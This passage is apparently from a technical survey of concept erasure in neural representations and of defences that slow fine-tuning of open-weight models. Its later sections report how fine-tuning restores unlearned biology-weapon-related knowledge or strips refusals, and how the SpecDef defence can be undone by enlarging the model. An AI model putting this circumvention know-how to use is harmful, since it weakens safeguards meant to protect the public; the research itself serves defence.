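Linear erasure can still remove a concept that a model arranges nonlinearly. Suppose a model places the 12 months at equal distances around a circle. No single direction encodes the month, but each month has a different average position, so a linear probe with 12 outputs can identify them all. LEACE would remove the whole plane of the circle. But if the concept is whether the month's number is odd or even, both groups average to the centre of the circle. A linear probe then does no better than a constant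 guess, and LEACE changes nothing, even though the answer can be read exactly from the position on the circle. Whether linear erasure works depends on both how people define the concept and how the model encodes it.

Lee and colleagues describe a real example in a network trained to play the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear encoding. But accuracy reached 99% when the probes classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. A piece's colour follows from whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, just as Z in the four-point example follows from two numbers, neither of which is informative about Z on its own. Using LEACE to hide colour would probably leave most of the information about ownership in place, and anyone who knew whose turn it was could work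 out the colour from that.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear encoding makes sense only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Theoretical arguments for linear encoding mostly concern a language model's last layer, yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. How often two things appear together in the training data may also matter. In two language models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but not between companies and their chief executives, who are mentioned together less often. Showing that a concept is linear in one layer of one model therefore gives little basis for assuming it is linear elsewhere.

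The right class of adversary depends on what the erasure is for. Someone who wants to stop a model from using a concept needs a guarantee against everything the rest of the model can compute. Linear predictors are a reasonable choice at the last layer, but they are too weak at a middle layer, even if the model originally encoded the concept linearly. The class of all predictors would be too broad, since it includes computations the model could never carry out.

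The dispute over linear encoding matters much less for privacy, because a leaked secret does the same harm whether or not the model ever used it. A privacy guarantee therefore has to cover every classifier an attacker could realistically train, including small neural networks like those in these tests, which take very little compute to train.

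## Can the guarantee be extended to nonlinear probes?

LEACE rules out every linear probe by giving all groups the same average representation. The same idea works for many nonlinear probes, because a nonlinear probe is often a linear probe on a longer list of numbers, or features, computed from X. In the four-point example, where Z is 1 if the two numbers in X have the same sign, a linear probe fails on the two numbers alone but succeeds once their product is added. To rule out such probes, an edit has to make the groups' averages equal for every feature on the list.

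A longer list covers more adversaries, but its averages are harder to equalise. If the list is rich enough, equal averages imply that the edited representation R is independent of Z, which would protect against every adversary. Researchers have proved what an edit must achieve for each list, but for the richest lists, nobody has proved that the edits computed in practice achieve it.

### Equal covariances

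A quadratic predictor takes a weighted sum of the numbers in X, their squares and their pairwise products, and adds a constant. It is therefore a linear predictor on the list of all these terms, so the LEACE theorem applies. If every group has the same averages and covariance matrix, no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove this in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* and extend it to cubes and higher powers. They also prove the converse for log loss.

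In the four-point example, both groups average (0, 0), but the covariance between the two numbers is 1 when Z is 1 and −1 when Z is 0. Deleting the second number removes this difference and leaves only the first, from which no predictor can infer anything about Z.

Equal covariances do not usually make X fully independent of Z. Suppose X consists of three independent numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z is 1 when their product is 1. For either value of Z, every number averages 0, every square is 1 and every pairwise product averages 0. Quadratic predictors therefore can't use X to predict Z, but the product of all three numbers reveals it. Equalising the averages of triple products would rule out this example, but in the same construction with four numbers, the product of all four would still reveal Z.

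Each step also adds many more averages to equalise. A representation of 768 numbers has 768 averages, 295,296 distinct squares and pairwise products, and about 76 million distinct products of three numbers. *Bias in Bios* has 258,370 training biographies, so even the covariance matrix has more distinct entries than there are examples to estimate it from.

Quirke and Belrose derive QLEACE, the smallest edit that gives all groups the same average and covariance matrix. It shifts and stretches each group separately. The guarantee holds for the fitted eraser on the data used to fit it. But QLEACE requires the group label Z for every input, and an edit that depends on Z can add information about Z.

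For example, suppose the representation is a single number that can be −1, 0 or 1. The probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in group A, and 1/3 each in group B. If the groups are equally large, the best possible predictor of the group is right 58% of the time. Both averages are 0, but the variances are 1/2 and 2/3. QLEACE equalises the variances by multiplying group A's numbers by about 1.08 and group B's by about 0.93. Quadratic predictors now fail, but ±1.08 occurs only in group A and ±0.93 only in group B. A probe that can distinguish these values is right 83% of the time.

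The same thing happened with real images. Quirke and Belrose used QLEACE to hide the class of each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, then trained classifiers on the edited pictures. Simple networks learned more slowly. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, also did poorly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended lower than for unedited pictures. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". Pixel values have a fixed range, so the original pictures all lie in one box, and stretching each class differently gives each class a differently shaped box. A similar effect probably explains why a label-dependent edit made chest tubes easier to detect in the X-rays studied by He and colleagues.

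An edit that applies the same function to every input cannot add information. Quirke and Belrose's version first applies LEACE, then deletes the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. It leaves some quadratic information, so it loses the full quadratic guarantee. The covariance-matching step that Avitan and colleagues used in the MANCE benchmark is also approximate, since it deletes only two directions. On some image datasets, the approximate versions made learning easier than LEACE alone did. Quirke and Belrose conclude that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

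### Erasure in a kernel's feature space

Computing a very long list of features for every input is slow or impossible. A kernel is a formula that avoids the computation. It takes two representations and returns the number one would get by computing both lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For representations of two numbers, for example,

$$\kappa(x, y) = (1 + x \cdot y)^2$$

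gives the same result as multiplying two lists of six features:

$$\Phi(x) = \big(1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2\big)$$

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), equals the inner product of two infinitely long lists of features, one for representation x and one for representation y. It is 1 when the representations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. Linear erasure needs only these inner products, so it can run without computing the lists.

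Shao, Ziser and Cohen did this in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) with SAL, the orthogonal projection from the scrubbing tests. Their kernel version, kSAL, deletes the directions in the feature space that covary most with the concept. *LEACE* shows that SAL gives linear guardedness if it deletes every direction that covaries with Z. The same reasoning applies to kSAL inside the feature space, so the guarantee covers the computed eraser on the sample used to fit it. However, kSAL outputs an edited list of features instead of an edited representation. One can train a new classifier on these features, but the later layers of a language model cannot use them.

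As Akbari and colleagues point out, kernel erasure protects only against adversaries that are linear in the chosen feature space. It would give full independence only if the features roughly followed a Gaussian distribution. In the four-point example, the groups' average feature lists differ only in the last entry, √2·x₁x₂. Deleting this entry makes the averages equal, so every linear probe on the remaining features fails. But x₁ and x₂ are still on the list, so a probe that multiplies them recovers Z.

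Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, wanted an edited representation in the original space, and tested whether it would withstand other adversaries. They hypothesised that some kernel captures gender completely, so that erasing gender in its feature space would defeat every nonlinear probe. Their method has two stages:

1. Play the game from R-LACE in an approximate feature space of 1,024 dimensions.
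2. Train a neural network to turn each original representation into a new one whose features match the edited features as closely as possible.

They erased gender from GloVe word vectors with several kernels, then trained new probes. Before the erasure, every kind of probe was more than 99% accurate, compared with about 50% for chance.

| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe with other settings | Small neural network |
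|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Protection against the matching probe was fairly good for some kernels and poor for others. There was almost no protection against the neural network, which had a single hidden layer. Combining several kernels did not help. The results did not support the hypothesis that one kernel captures gender completely.

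Ravfogel's team explain that changing the kernel or its settings changes the list of features, and removing gender from one list need not remove it from another. This explanation is probably incomplete, because two polynomial kernels of the same degree, each with a positive constant term, produce the same features scaled differently. An exact guarantee for one would therefore also hold for the other, so the 98% suggests that the second probe used a different degree or that the erasure was inexact.

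The second stage will probably erase the concept inexactly. With a Gaussian kernel, κ(x, x) is always 1, so the feature list of every representation has length 1. Deleting a direction shortens every list that had a component along it, and a shortened list is not the feature list of any representation. The network can only find a representation whose features are close to the shortened list. The first stage's guarantees about the ideal solution of the game therefore do not cover the representations that people would use.

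The edit only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting professions from BERT's representations of the biographies, from 76.9% to 74.2% with the Gaussian kernel. Ravfogel's team also measured how much closer male names were than female names to the names of scientific fields, relative to artistic ones. Reducing this association did not require a nonlinear kernel, since the statistic fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one.

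### Matching whole distributions

Kernel erasure computes the features first and edits them afterwards. The alternative is to edit the representation first and then require the features of the *edited* representation R to have equal averages in each group. The distance between the two groups' average feature lists is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square can be computed with the kernel alone:

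$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(R_1, R_1')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(R_0, R_0')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(R_1, R_0)]$$

Here R₁ and R₁′ are two independent draws from the group with Z = 1, and R₀ and R₀′ are two from the group with Z = 0. The formula compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups.

The kernel determines what an MMD of zero means. With the degree-2 polynomial kernel, it means equal averages and covariances, the condition for ruling out quadratic predictors. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the average feature list determines the whole distribution, so an MMD of zero means that R is independent of Z.

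On the four points, the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.75. Deleting the second number brings it to exactly zero.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for an edit of this kind with LEOPARD, a method that looks for the orthogonal projection onto a given number of dimensions that minimizes the MMD between the groups. For concepts with more than two values, it minimizes the sum of the squared MMDs for all pairs of groups. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Fixing this number rules out trivial solutions, such as mapping everything to the same point, and the choice controls how much other information survives.

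LEOPARD erased gender from BERT's 768-dimensional representations of the biographies more successfully after a first pass with LEACE. In the synthetic tests, the earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

| Method | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
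| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the most common label | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions, the combined method hid gender about as well as KRaM, and its accuracy on professions was 14 percentage points higher. Reducing gender prediction to chance required going down to 50 dimensions, which lowered accuracy on professions by another 11 points. On tweets, LEOPARD was worse than FaRM and KRaM at both hiding race and preserving sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's restriction to projections. If a concept is encoded nonlinearly, a projection may have to delete many dimensions to hide it, which also deletes the other information in those dimensions.

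Full protection requires an MMD of exactly zero, which the trained eraser does not achieve. A projection onto 150 dimensions that makes two real distributions identical may not exist, and if it does, gradient descent may not find it. The benefit of running LEACE first is evidence that the MMD stays above zero, because at zero the groups' averages would already be equal and LEACE would not help. LEOPARD's last step can also undo some of the erasure, because it replaces the approximate projection learned in training with the nearest exact one.

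A small MMD also doesn't guarantee low leakage. Suppose R is a single number, equal to 0 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is only about 0.01, but a threshold at 0.05 identifies everyone's group correctly.

### HSIC and Obliviator

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between any two variables, so the concept need not divide people into groups. One kernel supplies features of R and another supplies features of Z. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of R and every feature of Z. For a sample of n examples, an estimate is

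$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

where K and L contain the kernel values for every pair of representations and every pair of labels, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages.

If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when R and Z are independent. For example, when the features of Z are the class indicators Z_j, zero covariance with every Z_j means that every class has the same average feature list, as in the LEACE theorem. Because the kernel on R is characteristic, every class then has the same distribution of R, so R and Z are independent.

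With these indicators and a two-valued concept, HSIC equals the squared MMD times 2p²(1 − p)², where p is the share of examples with Z = 1. On the four points it is 0.75/8, or about 0.09. So LEOPARD and methods that minimise HSIC have the same target for a concept such as binary gender, but they differ in which edits they allow.

Obliviator, the eraser from Akbari and colleagues, allows a series of small neural networks. It repeats two steps:

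1. **Reduce dependence.** Train a network with one hidden layer to minimise the HSIC between its output and the concept. To preserve other information, the objective also rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original representation, the network's input and, if available, the labels of a task.
2. **Make the remaining information easier to use.** Among smooth functions of the network's output, find those that have no covariance with the concept but covary strongly with the things worth preserving. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

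The first step minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R, Z) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R, X) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R, X_i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R, Y)$$

where X_i is the network's input in round i, Y is the task label and the weights τ set the priorities. The second step has an exact solution, which comes from an eigenvalue problem. Akbari's team tried to do everything at once with a single network of one or four hidden layers. Accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off before gender reached chance.

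After each round, the team trained new probes for the concept and the task. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much task accuracy each further reduction in leakage costs. To measure leakage they used the best of ten probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels. Obliviator's curves continued to chance on all three datasets. The best of the earlier methods stopped well short of it:

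| Data | Concept | Closest to chance, BERT fine-tuned for the task | Closest to chance, original BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that may mention another user | Race | 12 points | 12 points |
| Tweets labelled by sentiment | Race | 13 points | 9 points |
| Biographies | Gender | 14 points | 8 points |

The erasers could also use task labels in the tests on fine-tuned BERT, but not in those on the original BERT. Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of leakage. Task labels helped it considerably, and with them it could hide race in the tweets with little loss of task accuracy. Obliviator also kept more profession accuracy on representations from newer language models, which the team attribute to a cleaner separation of gender and profession.

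In one of their experiments, chance-level probe results were falsely reassuring. After they trained a single large network to erase gender, neural-network probes predicted it no better than chance, but a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. After they applied the second step to the same representations, the neural networks reached a similar accuracy, so the first probes had failed to learn information that was still there. In the MANCE benchmark, which used other models and fewer examples, Obliviator never reduced gender prediction to chance within the five-point damage limit.

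Akbari and colleagues describe full erasure as the expected result of driving HSIC to zero, but their proof applies to the ideal optimum. The training problem is not convex, so the method is not guaranteed to find that optimum. For speed, they replace the infinite feature list with between 1,500 and 6,000 random features, and two groups with different distributions can have equal averages on every feature in a finite list. Shrinking every representation towards zero would lower HSIC without removing any information, so they rescale each one to prevent this. They write that a closed-form guarantee for the best nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

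LEACE, by contrast, makes 768 averages exactly equal on the sample. Exact equality is impossible with a Gaussian kernel unless the edited representations of different people are identical. The feature lists of distinct representations are linearly independent, so if a sample of women and a sample of men share no representations, their average lists must differ. HSIC on the sample is therefore always above zero, and one has to judge whether the remainder is sampling noise or leakage.

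### The conditional autoencoder

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove the concept and to preserve everything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, which Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham published in October 2026, argues that HSIC is suitable only for removal. Zero HSIC means zero mutual information, but a higher HSIC does not always mean more mutual information. For example, multiplying every number in R by the same constant changes HSIC but not mutual information.

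Their eraser is a conditional autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns X into a code R of 512 numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct X from R and the true value of Z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC between R and Z. Since the decoder receives Z separately, R does not need to contain that information. After training, R is the erased representation.

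Reconstruction is a good target because a code R that is independent of Z retains the most information about X when R and Z together determine X exactly.

The paper's main theorem assumes that X = f(U, Z), where U stands for everything in the input other than the concept. It also assumes that U is independent of Z and that different pairs (U, Z) always give different representations. If reconstruction is perfect and R is independent of Z, then

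$$I(R;X) = H(X \mid Z) = H(U)$$

so the code retains everything except the concept. The four points satisfy these assumptions. Let U be the first number. The encoder keeps it, and the decoder, told whether the signs match, works out the second number.

Biographies do not satisfy them, because a person's profession is part of U and predicts gender. A larger share of nurses than of surgeons are women, so a code that reveals the profession must also reveal something about gender. The paper acknowledges that independence is an idealisation and uses a simulation to test what happens without it. U consisted of three numbers, and the team gradually strengthened the relation between the first number and a four-valued concept. Probes for the concept stayed near chance throughout. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code, while the first became steadily harder to recover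 as its relation to the concept strengthened.

On BERT's biographies, the autoencoder kept far more information about professions than Obliviator at a similar level of erasure. With gender accuracy at about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender, probes predicted the profession with these accuracies:

| Eraser | Uses profession labels | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
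| Conditional autoencoder | No | about 74% |
| Obliviator | Yes | about 61% |
| Obliviator | No | about 56% |

The advantage persisted on representations from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA. On LLaMA, the methods were compared at a gender accuracy of about 63%, well above chance. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the team trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off.

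The theorem describes a code that reconstructs X perfectly and is independent of Z, but the paper states that training is not guaranteed to produce one. The paper also proves that if small errors in X correspond to small errors in U, a low reconstruction error means that R and Z together still determine U closely. This result covers a trained autoencoder whose reconstruction error is known, but it guarantees only utility. It holds even for a code that reveals Z completely, so it does not limit leakage.

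In tests on tweets, the trained code was nearly but not fully independent of race. On the data about mentions, where guessing the majority class is right 50.1% of the time, a neural network with four hidden layers predicted race with 52.9% accuracy. A much simpler method, which classifies each tweet by the labels of its nearest neighbours, reached 57.3%.

The team also tested for dependence without training a probe. They computed HSIC between the codes and the race labels on new data, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large HSIC gets by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size, using a threshold that gives a false alarm in one sample out of 20 on average. The table shows in how many samples the test detected dependence:

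| Data and representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions, original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mentions, autoencoder | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment, original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment, autoencoder | 0 | 4 | 10 |

With 5,000 tweets, the test detected dependence in at least half of the samples, though a researcher with only 1,000 would have found no sign of it. These codes therefore do not meet the theorem's condition, and an attacker with enough labelled data may be able to exploit the remaining dependence.

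## What can be promised when the attacker can fine-tune the model?

The guarantees so far cover an attacker who receives edited representations and trains a classifier on them. An attacker who has the model's weights can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning changes the representations, so guarantees about the original ones do not carry over.

LEACE, for instance, makes the groups' averages equal only on the representations used to fit it. In the earlier example with two numbers, it replaced (x₁, x₂) with (x₂/2, x₂), because the groups differed only in the average of x₁. Suppose fine-tuning makes the earlier layers output the same two numbers in the opposite order. The unchanged edit now produces (x₁/2, x₁). The groups' averages become (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), so a linear probe can tell them apart again. A defender could refit the edit, but an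 attacker has no reason to and can run the model without it.

No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model from scratch. A defence can at most guarantee that fine-tuning the released model will take a certain amount of effort. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude attackers who have the resources to train from scratch, and judge a defence by how many training steps it adds.

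### Can training get round linear erasure?

*LEACE* leaves open whether a model would learn to encode a concept nonlinearly if its developers erased the concept at every layer throughout training.

The closest test in a hidden layer is the bird experiment by Fel and colleagues, in which nonlinear traces of the background remained after training with LEACE at one layer. The experiment does not show whether training created new traces.

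Quirke and Belrose instead applied LEACE to the inputs. In each of three sets of labelled pictures, they gave every class the same average image, then trained networks to classify the results. To measure difficulty, they plotted the loss on new pictures against the number of training examples and took the area under the curve. A larger area means a network needs more data to learn the task. Linear erasure increased both this area and the final loss for every architecture they tested. The effect varied little with the width or depth of the network, so larger networks did not overcome it.

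Linear erasure slowed learning but did not prevent it. This result only partly answers the question, because the pictures already contained plenty of nonlinear information about their classes. *LEACE* proposed erasing a concept at every layer during training, which neither experiment did.

### How long removed knowledge stays removed

Most research on attackers who can fine-tune concerns unlearning, which changes a model's weights to remove knowledge or an ability. The usual test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge.

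Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences. Nine alter a finished language model, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The tenth is training data filtering, tested on a model whose developers had used it. The team fine-tuned each model until it scored above 60% or broke down, and repeated this at five learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step.

At the highest learning rate, the nine altered models reached the target after an average of 20 to 66 steps, compared with 10 for an untreated Llama. At the four higher rates, 33 of the 36 averages were below 80 steps. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine models were still below 60% after 510 steps. A defence can therefore look durable if its developers test it at only one learning rate.

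These numbers measure more than biology knowledge. The untreated model rose from 48.2% to over 60% in as few as 10 training steps, which is too few to teach it much biology. It probably got better at handling the test format.

The attacker also needs few examples. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a common unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model, which then scored 26% on the biology test, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on 60 examples raised the score to 63%.

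One explanation for this speed is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. This is hard to check in a large model, so Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network learned to recognise several logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and the weights show how it encodes each one. The team erased a clause in one of three ways:

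- **Gradient ascent** trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- **A task vector** is the change in weights that extra training on the clause would produce. The method subtracts it.
- **Distillation** trains a new network to imitate the old one, using no examples of the clause.

They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 passes through the data. The table shows the median number of passes before a network again recognised 80% of the examples of the erased clause:

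| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed |

When a clause had been erased by gradient ascent or a task vector, fine-tuning could recover it without any examples of it. These two methods had barely changed the direction of the relevant weights, whereas the distilled network had a completely different encoding. During recovery from the task vector, between 91% and 100% of the weights' movement lay along the line of the original erasure, while random movement would average about 42% for a clause with four inputs. Fine-tuning was therefore largely reversing the erasure, at least in these tiny networks.

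### Filtering the training data

Distillation held up best because the new network had never learned the clause. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered to remove documents about dangerous aspects of biology.

The team first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In the basic version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. In the strictest version, the team dropped all of them, about 8.4% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

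The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which took about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods withstood several hundred steps at most. Yet even this longer attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training.

In the tests by Rosati's team, the filtered model also resisted fine-tuning for longer than the nine altered ones, but by a much smaller margin. At the second-highest learning rate, it scored 47.6% after 510 steps. At the highest, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. The two teams' results are hard to compare because O'Brien's team used a single learning rate and removed questions that a model can answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so the filtered model's starting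 score of 40.8% in Rosati's tests is weak evidence that it knew any of the biology.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. Filtered models did well on biology questions when O'Brien's team supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The team note that anyone who can find such passages could read them directly, so the model may add little.

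The team also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, expecting this to help further. It did not, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores.

### How curvature limits the speed of training

These results are measurements rather than guarantees, since a different attack might have done better. Rosati and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason why fine-tuning should be slow, and found one in the curvature of the training loss.

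Write F(θ) for the loss of a model with weights θ on the attacker's data. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of F, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. The loss is L-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than L times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla F(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

The smallest such L is the smoothness constant. A large L means that the loss curves sharply somewhere, so a long step can overshoot.

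Suppose a model has two weights and the loss is

$$F(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

with L greater than 1. Each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − ηL and w₂ by 1 − η. If η exceeds 2/L, w₁ grows at every step and training diverges. With a safe choice of η = 1/L, w₁ reaches its best value immediately, but w₂ shrinks by a factor of only 1 − 1/L per step. Bringing w₂ down to 1% of its starting value takes about 460 steps if L is 100, and about 46,000 if L is 10,000.

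The paper gives two general bounds. Let θ₀ be the released weights and θ* the weights that training is heading for. Gradient descent with η = 1/L is certain to find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε once the number of steps k satisfies

$$k \ge \frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Nesterov's method adds a form of momentum to gradient descent. If the loss is convex, this method is certain to come within ε of the lowest loss once

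$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the first number of steps by 100 million, and the second by about 100.

Both formulas give a number of steps that is guaranteed to be enough for the attacker, who may need far fewer. No method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate for every convex loss, but the loss on a particular harmful dataset may be much easier to minimize than the worst case. The limit on the learning rate helps the defender more directly. Many language models learn nothing below a certain learning rate, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the defender can make L so large that training diverges at every rate above that threshold, no learning rate works.

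Besides L, the formulas contain the distance between θ₀ and θ*. Rosati's team argue that a defender can do little to increase this distance, because a pretrained model already starts close to weights that suit most tasks. They also considered trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum, but such traps are rare, hard to find and often easy to escape.

### Raising the curvature with SpecDef

A defender can raise L by enlarging the singular values of the model's weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along particular directions. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers has the output abx. With the squared loss ½(abx − y)², the curvature with respect to a is (bx)². If the defender makes b ten times larger and a ten times smaller, every output stays the same, but the curvature with respect to a rises a hundredfold.

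For larger networks, the curvature is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. L is at least as large as H's largest singular value, σ₁(H). Some blocks of H are products ABC in which B is one of the weight matrices, and the paper proves that

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2$$

for any choice of singular values r₁ of A and r₂ of C. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the stretched directions of the three matrices line up. If they line up badly, a cosine may be close to zero and the bound becomes useless. A defender therefore has to check by experiment that enlarging B has the intended effect.

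SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α and adds a layer next to each modified layer to cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. In most experiments, SpecDef multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. With α set to one billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

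With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore the biology knowledge of an unlearned Llama model diverged, usually within about 10 steps, and the test score stayed near its starting value of 20%. The paper defines divergence as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It counts divergence as a success for the defender because the attacker is left with a damaged model.

Removing the model's refusals was harder to prevent. The table shows fine-tuning on harmful conversations at the lowest learning rate:

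| Factor α | Average steps until success or divergence | Final harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 293 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4% |

SpecDef can be worse than no defence if it is applied too weakly. With the two smaller factors, some models diverged, but the average score still passed the attacker's target of 60%, and much sooner than without a defence. A sharper loss also has larger gradients, so training is faster as long as it remains stable.

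Optimisers that adjust to curvature did not overcome the defence either. Muon, the most successful of the three the team tried, still diverged in every run once α reached 100,000.

SpecDef also worked on an image generator from which researchers had erased nudity. Fine-tuning an unprotected version brought the number of nude body parts detected in 205 images back up to 311. An earlier defence reduced this to 128, and SpecDef reduced it to zero. A broken model would also score zero, so this result is no evidence that the protected model remains usable after the attack.

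### What it costs to undo the defence

The paper's limit theorem shows that an informed attacker can defeat SpecDef by making the model larger. If the largest singular value in the defended weights is M, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times larger. For M = 1,000,000, a model twice the size brings the value down to 1,000, and one six times the size brings it down to 10. The defender can raise M by huge factors with almost no effort, but each such increase adds only modestly to the model size the attacker needs.

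A second theorem shows that, under some assumptions, including bounded inputs and nonlinear components that do not amplify their inputs much, a defender can raise curvature without limit only in the weight matrices. Any other defence that works by raising curvature is therefore open to the same attack. Data filtering is different, because restoring fast training does not restore knowledge that the model never had.

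Rosati's team tested SpecDef on a small language model with 360 million parameters. Without a defence, the model's refusals disappeared within 10 fine-tuning steps. The team applied SpecDef to all its layers, which more than doubled its size. The model then had to grow by a factor of about 4 for α = 100,000 and 6 for α = 1,000,000 before training worked again.

For α = 10,000,000 the paper gives a factor of 10. But the reported memory use rose only from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, a factor of 5.7, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A hobbyist could easily meet these requirements, though they would be more of an obstacle with a very large model.

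Treating fewer layers makes the attack easier. When the team had treated only one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small increase in size was enough for the attack to work even with α at one billion, and the biology score passed 60% within 30 steps.

### Slowing only harmful training

SpecDef slows all fine-tuning, including the harmless fine-tuning that is a major reason to release a model's weights. Model immunization aims to slow training only on harmful tasks. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines immunization precisely for a simple case, in which the released model is a linear map from inputs to features. The attacker leaves this map unchanged and trains a linear model on the features, using gradient descent on the squared error.

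The speed of this training depends on the condition number κ, the largest singular value of the Hessian divided by the smallest. In the two-weight example, κ equals L. If w_t are the attacker's weights after t steps and w* are the best weights, then

$$\|w_t - w_*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w_*\|^2$$

After 100 steps, the bound falls to 37% of its starting value if κ is 100, but only to 99% if κ is 10,000. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if its features make κ much larger for the harmful task than the raw inputs would, without increasing κ for the permitted task or reducing the model's performance on it.

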